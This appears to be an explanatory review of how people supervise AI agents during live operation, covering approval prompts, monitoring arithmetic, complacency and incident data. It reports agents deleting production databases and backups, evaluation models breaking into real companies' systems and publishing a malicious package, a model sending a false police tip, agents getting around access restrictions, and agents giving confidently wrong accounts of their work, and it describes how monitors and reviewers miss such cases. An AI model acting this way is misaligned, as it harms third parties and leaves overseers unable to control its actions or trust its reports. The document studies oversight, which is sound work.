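# How human overseers respond when AI agents behave anomalously during live operation

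## What it means to supervise an AI agent while it works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on files, accounts, websites or other systems. For example, an engineer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to find out why the checkout page charges some customers twice, and to fix it. The agent reads the shop's code, edits several files, runs the tests, finds what look like duplicate rows in the table of orders and prepares a command to delete them from the live database. The engineer didn't ask for the deletion, which may be necessary or may destroy a day of real orders. The engineer, who has been answering email in the meantime, is the overseer, the person responsible for watching the agent and stepping in. The deletion is an anomaly, meaning behaviour that departs from what the overseer asked for, permitted or expected, whatever its cause.

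*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need. It set out to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours.

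Engineers and psychologists were studying this kind of job in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed. They call it supervisory control, meaning that a machine carries out a task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to the way a manager gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. The supervisor of a machine repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns for the next round. Their example of a simple case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door. That operator can see everything that matters, but in the complex systems that worried Sheridan and Hennessy, no supervisor can be aware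 of every event at once. The engineer at the shop is closer to the complex case, because the engineer sees the work mainly through the agent's own window.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The engineer can supervise the agent in three ways. The first is to approve each action, which means the agent stops before it acts and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action. The second is to watch the agent work, ready to interrupt. The third is to leave it alone and review the result afterwards. The choice hardly matters for most of the job, since a bad edit to a file is easy to reverse, but it matters a great deal for the command that deletes orders. An approval prompt lets the engineer refuse the deletion before it happens. If the engineer waits to review the run the next morning, the deleted orders can be recovered only if somebody kept a backup.

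Developers seem to do little monitoring while an agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Much of the developers' oversight came before the run, when they wrote instructions, listed forbidden actions and drafted plans with the agent. They talked most about reviewing finished work. Live monitoring was rare, and those who did look at an agent's log mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect cues, such as a run that took abnormally long. The researchers suspect that this has to do with the developers' practice of splitting work into small pieces, which finish before there is much to watch.

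Usage data from a larger population suggest a similar shift away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work, from the agent's start to its next stop). Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show how often users failed to step in when they should have.

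Claude Code has since moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans would by default replace most approval prompts with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The shop's live database is a fair example of such infrastructure.

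Reviewing an agent's work afterward can also miss choices that the agent made during a long run and never brought to the user's attention, such as an assumption it adopted because the instructions were incomplete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of whether automated monitors can find these choices and point the user to the evidence for them.

### The stages of a response and the time budget

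If the engineer does see the deletion coming, the response has five stages: noticing that something is wrong, explaining it (is the agent clearing real duplicates, or has it mistaken repeat customers for errors?), deciding what to do, acting, and recovering, which here means restoring lost orders and checking what else changed. The engineer can act by refusing, pausing, correcting, stopping or taking over. Each of these is an intervention, meaning anything an overseer does to change the course of a running agent.

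How long all this may take depends on the time budget, the time between the first sign of an anomaly and harm that nobody can undo. If the overseer goes through the stages in order, the intervention prevents that harm only if

*time to notice + time to explain + time to decide + time to act < time budget*

The time to act ends when the agent stops, which may be some time after the overseer presses the button. The sum excludes recovery because recovery deals with repairable damage.

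Suppose the agent announces its plan to delete rows 60 seconds before the command runs. The engineer looks up from the email after 30 seconds, needs 90 to work out what the agent is doing, and takes 10 more to decide and to stop it. This takes 130 seconds in total, by which time the orders have been deleted. If the engineer pauses the agent before investigating, the pause comes after 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, and the engineer can spend the next 90 working out what the agent was doing.

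The stages have no fixed order and can overlap. For example, an overseer may read the log while typing a correction, and learn from the agent's reaction that the first explanation was wrong. Pausing early must leave a safe state, in which the halted agent and the systems it was changing do no further harm. A database halfway through a change may not be in a safe state. A stage can also stall if an overseer holds on to an explanation after evidence against it has appeared (a fixation error), or keeps working on one problem while a more urgent one goes unattended elsewhere (cognitive lockup).

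The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that manual shut-down is workable when the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When a failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures of medium speed, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think. Some agent failures clearly belong in the fast category. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor that was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it deleted the production database of the company PocketOS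 and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds.

The time an overseer has to intervene depends on the surrounding system as much as on the agent. With a backup beyond the agent's reach, what it did in those nine seconds would have been only an inconvenience. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the estimate relies on Claude's own classification of single actions, and Anthropic could not see how those actions combined into longer sequences. A silent failure is an error that triggers no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. If the first sign comes after the harm, the overseer has no time to prevent it.

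### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Ironies of Automation* is a short essay on process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and it reports no experiment of its own. It argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest, including abnormal situations, to the operator. The operator therefore faces the hardest interventions with less practice than someone who ran the plant by hand.

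Bainbridge applies this to several kinds of ability. Physical skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process oscillating when something is already wrong with it. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people best recall what they use often, and they build such knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens. Knowledge of the current situation takes time to assemble. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must take over suddenly has only minimal information.

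When monitoring a system in which almost nothing happens, even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. They also check a system less when it has usually worked, a tendency called automation complacency. If designers use a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, then a person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The person can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

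Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then letting the program fail. They measured situation awareness, roughly a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the automation was working, and the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Training slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, split this "out-of-the-loop" problem into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble understanding what state it is in. The problem lengthens the noticing, explaining and deciding parts of the time budget.

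A follow-up experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared different ways of dividing a task between person and computer. When the computer carried out the task without the operator, recovery from automation failures was worse. This is a concern for AI agents because people use them to carry out tasks.

There is some direct evidence on whether these findings hold for AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent that returned correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. This fits the older work on monitoring, but the study concerns delivered code and does not test whether people lose skill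 or take over badly. The evidence on skill is mostly reports from users. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took a good while because they had not written the code themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from people who write or make decisions with AI help, so its claim about people who oversee agents remains a plausible prediction.

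### How supervising an agent differs from running a control room

The older studies dealt with trained operators of machines that did one fixed job. The engineer at the online shop has no training in supervision and has given the agent an open-ended task. The agent works at machine speed, can explain itself in words, and faces few physical limits. Some of these differences make supervision harder, and others make it easier.

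Users' lack of training should worsen the problems found in older research. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent is also its overseer, pursuing a goal while checking how the agent pursues it. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skill, but an ordinary user may never have had the skill to take over when the agent gets stuck. Open-ended tasks should also make monitoring harder. Bainbridge proposed, among other things, a display that shows the target value of each variable so that a deviation stands out. A task like "Fix the double charges" has no target value, and an unexpected step may be an error or a clever solution.

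An agent's speed strengthens the point that nobody can check a faster decision-maker in real time. But it should weaken the finding about fading attention, at least for short runs, because the median turn in Anthropic's data lasted around 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. This may change, since by August Anthropic was recommending its newer models for work that runs for hours.

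An agent's ability to explain itself should help its overseer, provided the explanation is accurate. Bainbridge complained that an operator who disagrees with a computer often cannot trace its decisions back to the point of disagreement, whereas an engineer supervising an agent can ask it. But developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues described a gap between what agents say they are doing and what they do. One estimated that about 10% of agents' accounts were wrong, all of them stated confidently. An inaccurate account is arguably worse than none, because it gives the overseer a wrong explanation just when they are looking for one.

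Physical limits give an operator time to respond, since a tank takes time to overflow, but an agent is limited mostly by its permissions. In the PocketOS case, the agent had a digital key issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to destroy production data. Without physical delays, overseers should have less time to respond, which strengthens the older warnings about taking over in a hurry. However, halting software doesn't carry the danger of shutting down an aircraft in flight, which is Bainbridge's example of a process that people must stabilise because they cannot shut it down. Much of the trouble with faded manual skill comes from having to stabilise such processes. An overseer who can freeze the agent, and whose organisation keeps backups the agent cannot reach, avoids most of that trouble. The findings about quickly understanding an unfamiliar situation should therefore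 carry over best, and those about manual skill least.

### The record of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues have assembled the broadest collection of actual failures so far. On June 17, 2026, they took a snapshot of two public repositories of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each candidate against the news reports behind it and excluded 135 that did not concern an agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the trouble did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted the remaining 695 into 12 kinds of failure, and also by autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each contribution the system made and high if the system took the lead while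 the person delegated, approved or observed.

Three of the 12 kinds bear directly on the stages of a response. An incident can count under more than one.

| Kind of failure | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
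| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and control did not return | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| All incidents in the collection | 695 | 453 | 242 |

Each kind of failure looks different at low and high autonomy. An unnoticed error at low autonomy was typically in a finished product that looked right, like the invented references in a consultancy's report to the Australian government. At high autonomy, the error spread to other products. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw. Failed interventions at low autonomy often involved chatbots that carried on after a user objected. At high autonomy, staff could not promptly stop the agent, as when an Australian telecom firm's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to halt it.

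The missing chance to intervene is the most concentrated of the three in high-autonomy cases, which make up about a third of the collection but 54 of these 60 incidents. This is expected from the time-budget condition, since an agent that completes more steps between human checks can use up the whole budget before anyone looks.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well. The repositories hold what became public, which probably favours severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and leaves out most of what companies caught internally. The count of unnoticed errors includes only those that somebody eventually noticed. The search also missed some incidents. In a sample of 280 records that had been passed over, the researchers found 23 that belonged in the collection, which would scale up to about 230 missed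 incidents, although none of the 23 required a new category of failure.

The comparison between low and high autonomy has further weaknesses. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones cluster in the later years, so part of the contrast is between older and newer systems. Many of the low-autonomy examples are chatbots that barely act on anything. The high-autonomy group combines users who approved a plan beforehand with users who saw only a summary at the end, which rules out any comparison between approving, watching and reviewing. The repositories also don't record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds that public databases usually lack the agent's reasoning and other sensitive data, and calls for developers to keep activity logs for investigators. Without such logs, it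 is seldom possible to tell when the first sign appeared or how long the overseer took over each stage.

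## Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

In 152 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, nobody noticed the anomaly in time. Carelessness may explain some of these, but conscientious people also miss faults when faults are rare. Their attention fades over a long watch, they check less after a run of successes, and when they do check, they don't expect to find anything wrong.

### Why people miss rare faults

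The fading attention that Bainbridge described in plant operators also affects people who supervise partly automated cars. Over a 40-minute simulated drive, people watching for hazards that the car might not handle got worse at detecting them. They also did worse when they had more to keep track of, and they found the work demanding and stressful. So watching may be tiring as well as boring. Watching file names and commands scroll past in an agent's log is probably tiring in much the same way.

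Automation complacency is a different problem, because it depends on what else the overseer has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that sometimes failed to deal with engine faults. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

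The participants could evidently see the failures when they looked. They seem to have looked less because they had other work to do and no recent reason to worry about the automation. The engineer at the online shop, who answers email while the agent works, is in much the same position, or perhaps a worse one. An agent can be very reliable at editing files and much less reliable at deciding which orders are duplicates, so a long run of good edits is poor evidence that it will identify duplicates correctly.

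Users of AI agents also report that their attention drifts. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Some skipped checking on purpose for unimportant tasks, which is reasonable. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

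Overseers who rarely expect a problem can misjudge one even while looking straight at the log. After a thousand harmless commands, a command that deletes rows is most likely cleaning up a test table, and an engineer who assumes so will nearly always be right. Shorter watches should help with tiredness and fewer competing tasks with complacency, but most odd-looking actions will still be harmless, which also causes trouble for automated monitors.

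### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company has a monitor that reads every action its agent takes and alerts a person when an action looks harmful. The agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- All alerts: 9 + 200 = 209

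Only 9 of the 209 alerts are real, which is about 4%, or one in 23. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *h* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

*share of alerts that are real = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)*

When *p* is very small, false alarms outweigh everything else because so many harmless actions can trigger them. Changing one number at a time shows which one matters most.

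| Case | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| The monitor catches every harmful action | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2% | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | 201 | 0.9 | 0.4% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold greatly raises the share of alerts that flag harmful actions, while a perfect catch rate hardly raises it. Making agents safer lowers the share. In the last row, agents take a tenth as many harmful actions, but the overseer gets almost as many alerts, and each is about a tenth as likely to flag a harmful action.

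An overseer who dismissed all 209 alerts unread would be right 96% of the time. Reading them all, at two minutes each, would take about seven hours and reveal nine harmful actions. The first alerts are also likely to discourage the overseer. If real alerts are randomly mixed with false ones, there is about a 41% chance that the first 20 are all false. An overseer who then opens only a third of the alerts, with no way to tell which matter, will on average find three of the ten harmful actions, which reduces the effective catch rate from 90% to 30%.

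*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls the neglect of automation "disuse" and names false alarms as a common cause, often because designers gave too little thought to the base rate. Better alarm design can reduce false alarms, but the share of alarms that are false still depends on how rare real failures are.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag flaws in training environments, the practice tasks on which the company trains its models. A person had to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags were false, so it's unclear whether the reviewers had learned to distrust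 the monitors or were just short of time. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### How people miss a silent defect

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows in detail how people miss an agent's faults when no alert points to them. Each of the 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, did six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent defect, and one with a visible failure. The silent defect passed the automatic checks participants had to run before handing the work over, while the visible failure came with a comment pointing out the problem. The order varied between participants.

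The researchers told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

In one task, the agent had to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find the mistake by reading the code or by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

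Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. The second-round rate therefore partly describes people who had been warned, though practice may also have helped. Some defects were also much harder to notice than others. Nine of 12 participants found the missing refunds, but only one noticed that the agent's code merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

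People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the feedback between rounds barely changed this. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on a five-point scale in the task where they caught the defect. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference is partly a result of noticing it.

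By going through messages, test runs and edits, the researchers worked out how far participants got in each task.

| How far the participant got | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
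| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed one further defect in each round by other routes. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 tasks it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In six more, participants relied on the required checks alone. These two groups account for 29 of the 43 misses. In five of the other 14, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced the revealing evidence but misread it, which resembles a fixation error. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

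The amount of checking hardly changed between rounds. Participants improved most clearly at recognising the defect, while the rise in task-specific checks was too small to rule out chance. This makes it hard to measure oversight by counting clicks or messages. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not give a reliable sign either way.

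Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's scrutiny and that a single success was enough to undo it. That would fit the older work on complacency, but the evidence is weak. Only 12 participants had the first order and six the second, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the difference remained after a correction for that. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the failure's effect had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The drop to 9% looks more like chance in a very small group, or like some effect of the correct task itself.

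People may notice faults less or more often in everyday work than they did in this experiment. Participants met faulty code in four of the six tasks, far more often than most users of a good agent do, and people who expect fewer faults will probably miss more of them. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so an engineer with real orders to protect might try harder. The tasks were also short, and participants reviewed code that the agent had already written. Someone following a live run has less time and sees half-finished work, which should make silent errors harder to spot.

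### Do experienced users check better, or check less?

Practice might help people notice more problems. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code use full auto-approval about twice as often as beginners, yet they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they have learned when to step in. But they might also interrupt more because they check less overall and let more errors through, so the agent runs into more trouble.

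The interruption rate isn't enough to choose between these readings, because it leaves out the problems that users missed. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 9 turns in every 100, each time for a good reason. That user caught 90% of the problems if 10 turns went wrong, but only 30% if 30 did. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases, which is higher than the 5% rate of a beginner who had five bad turns in 100 and caught every one.

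Many interruptions also have little to do with anomalies. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Anthropic did not break these reasons down by experience, so the rise from 5% to 9% could come from any of them.

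Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, which steered beginners towards supervising that way. A beginner who refuses a bad command at the prompt has less need to interrupt later, so beginners may interrupt less often without catching fewer problems.

The approval and interruption figures by experience may also reflect selection. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged roughly five a day. These unusually heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

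Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents both this fall and the earlier rise as good news, and it may well be right both times, since a better agent needs less correction. But a count that can be good news whether it rises or falls is weak evidence by itself of how well people are watching.

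An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides a little independent evidence on the effect of experience. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result counts somewhat against the idea that using agents a lot teaches people to spot the agents' errors. To settle the question, someone would have to review a random sample of turns, including those that nobody interrupted, and count the anomalies that users at each level of experience missed or let pass.

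### Anomalies found weeks or months later

An overseer was present in the cases above, but in several incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026, nobody appears to have been following the run, and the company learned what its models had done much later.

| What happened | When | When and how Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator |
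| Three other Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | April 2026 at the earliest | By July 24, 2026, in a review that followed a disclosure by OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to a police website | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026, in an internal review |

The break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a machine in a fictional network, and was told it had no internet access when a setup mistake had in fact given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases discovered. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software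 package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

A person reading along during these runs would have had hours to react, unlike the nine seconds in the PocketOS case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The transcripts also contained signs of trouble. In all four of its runs against the company, Opus 4.7 eventually noted in its written reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and then argued itself out of the idea. But Anthropic watched only some high-risk tests live, and for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

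Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The review in July covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them belonged to the three incidents. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including even one of the six, and a 10% sample a little under an even chance. (Anthropic doesn't give the size of its actual samples.)

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started its review for this kind of problem on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. As in the programming experiment, a search for one specific kind of fault succeeded where general checking had not. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

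Even the targeted search was incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that also had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

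Using AI to do the reading solves the problem of volume but can introduce new blind spots. Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly stated that everything was a simulation and the monitor also treated it as one. Another type, which blocks actions during a run, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

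The false tip came from a much more ordinary test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form as someone who might have information about a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and shut down the testing process responsible. Anthropic told the police on October 7 and published its account on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

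Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in a wider group of cases, including some in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or a login token. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. In the case of the tip, this was partly because the website marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The software registry's own security systems removed the booby-trapped package after about an hour. Both defences limited the harm without alerting anyone at Anthropic. Because the tip was filtered out as spam, nobody had a reason to ask who sent it, and the police did not know that an AI model had written to them until Anthropic told them.

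## Approving or refusing an agent's actions one at a time

An approval prompt removes the time limit on an overseer's decision, because the agent waits for an answer. If the agent at the online shop asks permission to delete orders, the engineer can investigate for ten minutes without any orders being deleted. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found such prompts in 15. How much protection they give depends on whether overseers use the extra time and whether each prompt contains enough information to judge the action.

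### What a prompt shows and what an answer allows

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a typical prompt. The overseer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and four possible answers. "Yes" allows the command once. "No" stops the agent unless the overseer adds a comment, in which case the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues. The overseer can also switch to the automated check or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which many products call "always allow".

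What "always allow" permits, and for how long, depends on the action. Permission to edit files ends with the session, but for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. In the example, the rule covers "npm test" followed by any text. An overseer who meant to give permission only for the current session may have given one that still applies a year later.

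Users commit to even more when "always allow" applies to a whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent answering a customer's enquiry. The agent searches the sales folder for prices and emails a brochure, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for both tools. Later the agent searches the user's entire home directory and emails sensitive files from it. No prompt appears, because the permissions cover any folder and any recipient.

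Even allowing an action once can permit more than the overseer realises. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever the script contains. The overseer would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

Approving actions one at a time turns live monitoring into a series of small judgements made with little context. For example, an engineer looks up from an email, sees one command to delete duplicates, answers and goes back to the email. To judge the deletion properly, the engineer would need to know how the agent identified the duplicates and whether a backup exists, and the command shows neither.

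### How carefully people answer

People who answer many prompts tend to pay less attention to each one, a problem known as approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee who reads the requests called it "exhausting". Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

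A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. If people do slow down for dangerous requests, skimming the rest would be a sensible use of limited attention. The survey can't establish that they do, because people probably overestimate how careful they are.

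Zhong and colleagues looked at what happens when review fails. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, and the rest describe security holes and other flaws. The researchers identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

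Like the 695 incidents, these reports can't show how risky it is to switch prompts off. The 80 reports involving auto-approval are 28% of the collection, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Auto-approval may therefore be about as common in ordinary use as in the reports, though the comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period. The 31 uninformative prompts are more useful evidence, because paying more attention to the same prompt would often not have helped.

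The most often quoted figure on approval fatigue is that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. Salerno and colleagues, for example, cite it alongside their own findings on fatigue. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in passing while comparing ways to run the agent. Another Anthropic engineering post attributes it to telemetry, the usage data the company collects from the product. In August 2026, the company gave a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic does not report how many of the requests deserved a refusal.

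You can't tell much from a high approval rate about how carefully people review unless you also know what share of the requests were harmless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%. Yet in a separate test with invented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, it refused 90%. Its approval rate is so high in ordinary use because nearly all the actions it reviews there are harmless.

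Planting dangerous requests and counting the refusals is a better test. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

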